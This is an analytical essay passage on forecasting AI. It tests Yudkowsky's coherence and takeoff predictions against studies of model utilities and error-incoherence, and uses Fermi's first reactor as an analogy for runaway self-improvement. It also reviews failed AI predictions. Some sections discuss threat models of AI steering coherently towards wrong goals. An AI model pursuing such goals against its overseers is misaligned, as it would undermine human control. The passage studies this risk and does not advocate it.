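Yudkowsky offered one advance prediction, that a large network trained until it solves many new problems will by default put weights on features of outcomes and on possible futures. It will then, he predicted, roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources among competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021. In a later conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions, around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could think of none in particular, and added that on his view of the future he was not supposed to know such things, except in "a rare flash of predictability".

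Yudkowsky fairly asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from the theories in Christiano's essay on takeoff, much of which explains why those theories need not fit even the record of human evolution. He said that general optimization has only two major examples so far, natural selection and humans. He thought that people who decline to reason from those examples with an explicit theory will rely on an implicit one. Soares, who was moderating, suspected that this was a large part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Ngo differed over which conclusions a given set of observations permits, and this might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities were so concentrated and Ngo's were not.

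When Ngo pressed the point, Yudkowsky said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, there would be no debate, because he would say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. He reserves very strong confidence for detailed formal theories that have made correct advance predictions. Otherwise he says that "it sure looks like X" and watches for a miracle.

The second law of thermodynamics shows how large that difference is. If an engine takes in heat at an absolute temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T₂, the greatest share of the heat it can turn into work is

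1 − T₂ ÷ T₁

Under the second law of thermodynamics, a heat engine running between 800 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 62.5 per cent of the heat it takes in into work, whatever its design or fuel. An engineer can measure the temperatures, the heat and the work, and one engine that ran steadily at 65 per cent between those temperatures would refute the law. Physicists also know where the law stops applying. Because it is statistical, tiny systems should violate it briefly, and the fluctuation theorem gives the probability. In 2002 a team at the Australian National University used a laser to drag a microscopic latex bead through water and observed such violations for up to about two seconds.

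Coherence arguments have not been tested the way physical laws have. No instrument measures utility, and Shah argues that some utility function fits any behavior. No one has stated how capable an AI must be before the arguments apply, so if a model behaves incoherently, a proponent can always say that it isn't capable enough yet.

Coherence arguments also depend on a premise that an engineer applying the second law of thermodynamics does not need. In the same conversation, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's old arguments about self-improvement had rested on an unstated premise that no other development would make them much less relevant. Progress through sheer hardware had proved that premise false. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud. The second law holds whatever route engineers take, but a forecast based on coherence could fail even if every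 theorem behind it is correct, because the AI that matters might be a kind of system to which the theorems barely apply.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

Language models have since made it possible to test something close to Yudkowsky's prediction. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of imagined events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to pick one. The researchers asked in both orders, then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each event:

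P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better event about 84 per cent of the time. The more accurately the formula predicts the model's choices, the closer the model is to having a single utility function.

The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Choosing at random between each pair would make a quarter of all triples circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their probabilities. In open questions, such as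 which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This is the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's prediction, but it has another possible explanation. Different models' utilities also became more alike with scale, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training text overlaps. A model could pick up consistent preferences from human writing without needing them to solve hard problems. One of their results also points the other way, because larger models discounted future money more hyperbolically, as people tend to. Economists treat hyperbolic discounting as a standard case of inconsistency. A hyperbolic discounter may take $100 now over $120 next month, yet choose $120 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve, and then want to reverse that choice a year later.

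The test also could not reveal preferential gaps, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, add that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. Their harder test resembles adding a dollar to the egg. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of Mazeika's events, checked the resulting seven-step ladders, and kept 100. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A ladder passes against a given statement if its win rate never falls from one step to the next.

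| OpenAI model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size were more consistent when they reasoned before answering, while larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. The test is strict, since a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure. But seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even the smallest model's preferences have a good deal of order, though less than the figures from Mazeika and colleagues suggest.

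The preferences a model shows also depend on how it is asked. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments and found nearly perfect transitivity. But changing an option's position in the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a plainly worse third option could change the strength of its preference between the other two. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used stated preferences to predict moves in the last round of strategic games, where no planning is needed. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models won for themselves.

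Yudkowsky's argument needs preferences that guide action, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for them directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time.

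The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But their work got worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so they didn't ignore the prizes entirely. The safest reading is that a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying any harder to bring about the ones it ranks highest, whereas Yudkowsky's cat adjusts every movement to catch the mouse.

### Do larger models fail more erratically?

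An agent that steers towards an outcome should reach much the same outcome each time, even if it takes different steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how models fail. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs from one attempt to the next, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would score near 0, and one whose every mistake was different would score 1.

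On science questions, software repairs and tests of safety-related attitudes, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions need more thought, the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic, though about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

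The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

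That conclusion depends partly on measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose that a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.12, of which 0.06 is variance. The larger model is less erratic in absolute terms, but error-incoherence has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent because consistent error fell faster than variance. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think that the training rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about most, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve.

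Hägele and colleagues found that attempts that happened to run long were erratic, but giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one of them. Their finding about long reasoning therefore need not contradict the ladder experiment, in which reasoning made preferences more consistent. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced variance, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But an AI acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again, so it would need some other way to correct itself.

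According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), developers increasingly train models to judge their own reliability and to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Long tasks also reward steady responses to setbacks, although models' personas still drift over long sessions. Buchanan and Foster showed that training can directly give an open model a chosen attitude to risk, with high precision. Future AI may therefore become as coherent as Yudkowsky expects because companies want reliable products. Coherence would then probably improve from one release to the next, and developers could measure the improvement.

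## The nuclear chain reaction as a model case

Since 2008 Yudkowsky has used the first nuclear reactor to explain how self-improving AI could take off suddenly. The reactor is probably the best historical case for forecasting from theory. Physicists worked out years in advance that a threshold should exist, and by the time they crossed it, they knew almost exactly where it was. But their forecasts became that precise only after a long series of measurements.

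### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about turning one element into another. He warned that expectations of getting power from such reactions were "the merest moonshine", in the words of *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933).

Rutherford had a good reason for this remark, though people often quote it as a blunder. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Rutherford argued that accelerating the protons took far more energy than the nuclei released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator. But Rutherford also said that people would probably never get commercially useful energy from the atom, which wrongly extended a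 sound conclusion about one method to every possible method.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he thought of using neutrons instead. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep a reaction going by itself.

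Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His theory described how a chain reaction would grow and why it needed a minimum mass, but he could not use it to determine which element would work, or whether any would. He first suspected beryllium, because a wrong published figure for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. His patent also relied on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. Later he suspected indium, until his own experiments ruled it out. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he then gave up and wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. Before the letter arrived, he learned that uranium could split.

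### From fission to the neutron count

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is a little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained that the uranium nucleus had broken in two, a process now called fission. Enrico Fermi had also split uranium in Rome in 1934, but he thought he had made heavier elements (U.S. Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982). So for more than four years, physicists had been producing the reaction Szilard needed without recognizing it.

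People could now test Szilard's condition. According to a history from OSTI, a US government science office, he still doubted that nuclear power would be worth its cost, but he wrote that fission might lead to atomic bombs. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, reasoned that the two fragments would have too many neutrons for their size and might shed more than one. That spring, they and a group led by Fermi, both at Columbia University, found that fission does release neutrons.

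This made a chain reaction possible but did not guarantee one. Fermi later assumed an average of 2.2 neutrons per fission. To keep the reaction going, at least one of these has to split another nucleus, so a reactor can lose no more than 1.2. Some escape through the surface, while impurities and uranium nuclei that don't split absorb others. When experimenters began measuring these losses in uranium and graphite in July 1941, they did not know whether enough neutrons would remain to sustain a reaction.

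The forecasts that theory could support thus changed greatly between 1933 and 1942. Before fission was discovered, theory supported only the conditional claim that a chain reaction would occur if a suitable element existed. After physicists counted the neutrons that fission releases, it supported the forecast that uranium might well be that element. They still had to measure the neutron losses before they could be confident that a reactor of practical size would work.

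### The multiplication factor

The quantity they needed was the multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Suppose that a source supplies one neutron, and that each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.9, the material amplifies the source 10 times. At 0.99 it amplifies the source 100 times, and at 0.999, 1,000 times. The intensity still settles at a fixed level in each case. Above 1 the sum is infinite, so the reaction keeps growing until something lowers k. A change from 0.999 to 1.001 is tiny, but it turns a steady reaction into one that grows without limit.

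The speed of that growth depends on how long each generation takes. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from fission are "prompt", released almost instantly. The fragments release the other 0.65 per cent or so, the "delayed" neutrons, seconds or more later. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives a doubling time of minutes or perhaps seconds for a reaction that needs the delayed neutrons to grow. A reaction that can grow on prompt neutrons alone doubles in a small fraction of a second.

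Fermi's reactor reached a k of about 1.0006. Without the delayed neutrons, k would have been about 0.994, too low to keep the reaction going, so the reaction could grow only as fast as those neutrons appeared. Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the intensity doubled roughly once a minute with all the control strips out. When a strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, was a centimetre from the balance point, the intensity took hours to change much. An operator could hold the reaction steady by occasionally moving the strip a centimetre or two, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure.

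Szilard could not have known this in 1933, because delayed neutrons come from the fragments of fission, and nobody had yet discovered fission. His theory gave him good reason to expect runaway growth above the threshold, but not a narrow range in which people could control it.

### Predicting the critical layer

Fermi's team built the reactor in November 1942 in a court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. The reactor, which they called a pile, consisted of layers of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rose with every layer. The physicists had already built about thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction.

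Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity to find the neutron intensity, A. Because A rises more and more steeply towards infinity as the pile approaches its critical size, it is hard to judge that size by eye from a plot of A. They plotted R² ÷ A instead, where R is the pile's effective radius. In theory, if an infinitely large pile of the same materials had a k of exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to R², and this ratio would stay constant. If k could rise above 1, the ratio would fall, reaching zero at the critical size.

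The first three columns below come from Fermi's report. The last column gives the layer where a straight line through the values of R² ÷ A in that row and the row above reaches zero.

| Layers built | Neutron intensity A | R² ÷ A | Critical layer on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
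| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Even this crude method gives a forecast within seven layers of the right answer when the pile is half built, and the errors are on the safe side. Fermi's own curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped building at layer 57.

Extending the raw intensity would have been misleading. It rose 2.8 times between layers 51 and 54, and another rise of that size would have given about 35,000 at layer 57, with no sign that the intensity would stop levelling off. The physicists needed theory to know what to plot and what zero would mean. They also needed the curve, because their earlier estimates were rougher. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The team had hung a balloon-cloth tent around it so that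 they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they never had to use it.

On the morning of 2 December the physicist George Weil began to pull out the last control rod in steps. After each step Fermi predicted where the intensity would level off, and each time he was right. In mid-afternoon he asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and said that the intensity would now keep rising. It rose for 28 minutes, to about half a watt, before Fermi had the reaction stopped. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for this kind of record of advance predictions.

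### How big was the jump?

The bomb that followed produced one of the largest technological jumps on record. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 about 5 million times. This is the jump that AI Impacts lists as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. With other assumptions about the earlier trend, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still puts it above 3,000 years.

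Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, the army paid about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. An extra atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is divided among the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

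Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over these two measures in 2021. Yudkowsky said that someone could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially a graph of destruction per unit of spending. Christiano thought the bomb had arrived more suddenly than almost any other technology, but not nearly as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected of AI. He estimated that it took a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars for the bomb to significantly improve destruction per dollar. He also did not think it a coincidence that the bomb came from the United States, which by his estimate accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. The bomb is an exception to his theory that large jumps are rare where people invest heavily, but the theory helps explain which country got it first.

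However, cost per ton is a poor measure of what changed in 1945. One aircraft could now destroy a city, which mattered a great deal to governments regardless of the explosive's price.

### Does AI have anything like k?

The pile is another of Yudkowsky's examples of gradual progress with sudden effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier".

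Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson in "The Tale of Chicago Pile-1", part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi stopped just above k = 1 because he knew that prompt neutrons alone would sustain the reaction if k were about 0.65 per cent higher. Someone who stacked up bricks to see whether anything profitable happened would have had no such warning. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even good physicists can make mistakes. The explosion in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as large as the bomb's designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people are nowhere near understanding AI as well as Fermi understood his pile.

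That is a strong argument for caution. But if nobody understands AI that well, nobody can calculate where its threshold is, or show that there is one. Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement resembles Szilard's theory of the chain reaction in 1934 more than Fermi's in 1942. It describes a process that would run away if a certain number were high enough, and that number is still uncertain.

If each AI system builds the next, as Forethought describes, the nearest counterpart of k is the returns parameter r, which also has a threshold at 1. But Fermi could distinguish a k of 1.0006 from 1, whereas estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1. He also had small piles made of the same materials as the large one, and could watch k approach 1. Research partly automated by AI might provide similar evidence, if forecasters could measure how much each improvement speeds up the next.

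Another difference is that adding neutrons did not change k, at least at the low power of Fermi's test. The arrangement of uranium, graphite and cadmium determined k, which stayed the same while the intensity rose thousands of times. An AI that improves itself may change its own returns, so even if r is above 1 today, it may not be after ten more doublings.

A more useful comparison is with delayed neutrons, which made up less than 1 per cent of the neutrons but set the reaction's pace for as long as it needed them to keep going. Chip factories, long training runs and human decisions could slow AI progress in the same way, even if they were a small part of the work. Progress could then speed up abruptly once AI no longer depended on them. The comparison does not show that this will happen, but it suggests measuring how much AI research still depends on slow steps and how fast it could go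 without them.

Grace objects that people confuse two kinds of jump. One is the quick change in a single pile from inert to very active when it reaches critical size. The other is the jump in the power of explosives, which happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Chain reactions don't explain this second jump, since ordinary explosives also work by them. Grace calculates that even if nuclear weapons had gradually grown stronger from the discovery of fission until 1945, explosives would still have made about a thousand years' worth of progress every year. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

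Her objection seems right. Self-improvement may resemble a chain reaction, but that is no reason to expect a jump in AI as large as the one in explosives. Yudkowsky needs separate evidence that some small change in design brings an enormous gain in ability, and his best candidate is still the step from chimpanzees to humans.

### Thresholds that people reached late, or never

Fusion power shows how a theory can be right about a threshold and still give a poor forecast. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. The same year the British engineer John Lawson correctly worked out how hot and dense a gas must be, and for how long, to give back more energy than it takes to heat. His condition plays much the same part in fusion as k does in fission.

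The gas was far harder to keep in place than the early designers expected, because it was unstable and leaked out of their magnetic fields. In January 1958 a British team announced that its ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but it withdrew the claim a few months later. In December 2022, 47 years after Bhabha's two decades had ended, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from fusion than it delivered to the fuel. Its lasers put in 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, but the facility was still not a power station, since running the lasers took about 300 megajoules.

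Physicists also compared gains with losses to work out whether other runaway processes were possible. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. In 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the conditions under which light bouncing between mirrors would gain more energy than it lost on each trip, and Theodore Maiman built a working laser in 1960.

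Theory can also fail to predict a jump. Before 1986, many physicists doubted that superconductors could work at temperatures much higher than 30 degrees above absolute zero. The material behind the 1987 jump in AI Impacts' list worked at about 93 degrees above absolute zero, and physicists still do not agree on why.

These examples are too few and too famous to show how often theory correctly predicts a jump. AI Impacts' count doesn't show this either, because it leaves out jumps that theorists predicted but nobody observed. A useful count would start from predictions written down in advance and record whether anyone had yet measured the quantity each one depended on. Szilard's early record would look poor in such a count, because he suspected that beryllium and indium could sustain a chain reaction and was wrong about both.

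## Predictions from theory that failed in AI research

Szilard learned within a few years that he was wrong about indium. People who forecast AI from theory have usually had to wait much longer to find out, but the field is now seventy years old and many of their predictions can be checked. The famous failures are remembered because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often theory fails. We can still see where the reasoning in them went wrong, which was rarely in the mathematics.

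### Theorem provers and Simon's deadlines

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Newell and Simon took this as evidence for a general theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, with rules of thumb to keep the search short, and that a computer can do both. The theory contained no dates, but in 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years computers would be able to do any work that a person can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of AI within a generation.

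No computer beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, when Deep Blue won largely by checking some 200 million positions a second. In 1985, the deadline for Simon's twenty-year prediction, no machine could clean a house or follow a children's story. The theory implied that computers could think, but not which kinds of thinking would be hard to program. Simon and Minsky judged this by how hard the tasks are for people, which is a bad guide. Computers find logic easy and seeing and walking hard, the reverse of people, a pattern researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

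*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Minsky and three other organizers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. The failure of this forecast would have been difficult to foresee. The organizers were leading experts with a careful plan, and Armstrong and his co-authors think their forecast would have looked like the most reliable one available. However, the assumption that most of the brain's processing is wasted deserved more doubt. Anyone who expected AI on machines like the IBM 701, which one of the organizers had designed, was making that assumption, because the 701 had only about nine kilobytes of memory.

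The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better from outside the field. His 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI* described a recurring cycle of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulty, which he expected to continue. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, which people interpret through context and unconscious processes. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient". But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers were near their limit, and that nobody could do anything directly towards making them intelligent. Like Rutherford, he explained well why one method was failing, but wrongly extended that explanation to every method.

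### What *Perceptrons* proved

Neural networks had a theoretical setback of their own. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It can learn many distinctions, but it can't learn to say whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, the weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. The perceptron must answer "no" when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must answer "yes" when either is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then

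w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t

and it also answers "yes" when both are on, which is wrong.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its feature detectors receives input from every point in the picture. These theorems are correct, but they apply to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the two-input problem. If that unit's output, h, is 1 only when both inputs are on, then x₁ + x₂ − 2h is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

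Minsky and Papert knew that networks with extra layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and they called on researchers to confirm or reject this. Many readers confused this judgement with the theorems and concluded that mathematics had ruled out neural networks.

The missing training method was backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight in each layer contributed to it. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, it became popular in 1986, and developers now use it to train language models. Minsky remained doubtful, writing in *Logical vs. Analogical* about two decades after the book that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", though he thought purely symbolic systems had a serious deficiency too. Numerical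 networks now prove new theorems, although they do much of their work in written words and symbols.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Grammar and a dictionary aren't enough to choose between the two meanings. A machine would also need to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, along with countless other facts that might matter in other sentences. Bar-Hillel concluded that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical".

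Bar-Hillel's prediction looked right for about half a century, as translation programs kept mistranslating sentences that require knowledge of the world, such as the relative sizes of boxes and pens. Language models now translate these sentences routinely. His premise that good translation requires such knowledge has held up, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write it down for the machine, fact by fact. A network trained to predict text learns these facts because they help it predict what people write.

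### Networks that should have overfitted

Statisticians had a better-developed reason to distrust large networks. A model that can fit many patterns can also fit accidents in its training data, a fault called overfitting. Learning theory puts a limit on the damage, which in rough form is

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(capacity ÷ number of examples)

where capacity measures how wide a variety of patterns the model can fit. When capacity far exceeds the number of examples, the limit guarantees nothing. A standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), warned that a model with no error at all on its training data will typically do poorly on new data.

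In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 randomly labeled pictures. It memorized every label, so it had the capacity to overfit. When trained on the true labels without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting, it also fitted the training pictures perfectly, yet it sorted about 86 per cent of new pictures into the correct one of ten categories.

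Two years later Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Even simple linear models can behave this way. Suppose a model learns from 100 noisy examples with p independent features, and when many solutions fit perfectly, it picks the one with the smallest weights. Noise with a variance of 1 then adds an average error of p ÷ (99 − p) when p is below 99, and of 100 ÷ (p − 101) when p is above 101.

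| Features (p) | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 features, hardly any choice of weights fits the examples, and noise badly distorts those that do. With 1,000, many choices fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across the features. A model with so many features may also miss part of the real pattern, a source of error the table leaves out.

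The formula only sets an upper limit, so double descent doesn't contradict it. Those who expected large networks to fail had treated the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. They had also ignored how training selects among the solutions that fit the data. Gradient descent tends to find fairly simple ones, and the formula doesn't take this into account.

### Two arguments against language models

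Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has often argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In a January 2022 podcast, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed no text explains this because it is too obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the end of that year, OpenAI's ChatGPT could answer such questions. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact from text only if somebody has stated it, which is close to Bar-Hillel's mistake.

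In 2023 he put forward a mathematical argument. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. If each has a probability e of taking the answer off track, and the model never gets back, then the probability that an answer of n words is still correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each word independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. LeCun said that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

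The algebra is right, but the result depends on the model never getting back on track. Suppose instead that at each word a model that has gone wrong has a 1 per cent chance, r, of correcting itself. The probability of being off track then levels off at

e ÷ (e + r) = 0.001 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 9 per cent

however long the answer becomes. Since 2024 developers have trained reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and this training strengthens habits such as checking a step and starting again. The models often write many thousands of words on a hard problem and do better than when they answer at once. LeCun was right that errors accumulate to some extent, and models still succeed less often on longer tasks. But the formula turned a difficulty that training could reduce into an impossibility.

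### Yudkowsky's own record

Yudkowsky's theories have also produced some predictions with specific dates. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collects several that he considers overconfident. Garfinkel chose them because they were bad, and says that a full record would look better. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010. He knew of a trend in the size of the smallest things people could manipulate, which was projected to reach a single atom in about 2035, but he thought that recent successes in manipulating single atoms had already overtaken it. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He later disowned everything he had written before 2003.

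In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked the claim that neural networks would produce intelligence because they resemble the brain. He argued that the resemblance is slight, and that two things that share one property need not share another. He also remarked that networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that this alone proved nothing. His reasoning was valid, but refuting one bad argument for networks gave no reason to expect them to fail. He also thought that people would need to understand an AI's design deeply to build it safely, and he regarded networks as too opaque for that. Networks are still opaque, but companies built them anyway. Yudkowsky has since admitted that he was wrong about their prospects.

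The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate the two men began in 2008 and compares how much later events would have surprised each man's readers.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand | Almost worthless as a route to AI | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI or brain emulations first | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
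| Passing learned content between AI systems | Very hard | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project | Mostly stay there | Spread to others | Hanson |
| Main source of progress | Better algorithms | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The last dispute, over how much computing power a mind needs, matters most. Yudkowsky estimated in the debate that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but someone who believed it would not have expected the next decade's progress to depend on ever larger amounts of computing. The essay gives Hanson a slight lead overall, crediting his rule of relying only on ideas that have already made successful predictions, which in his case came from economics.

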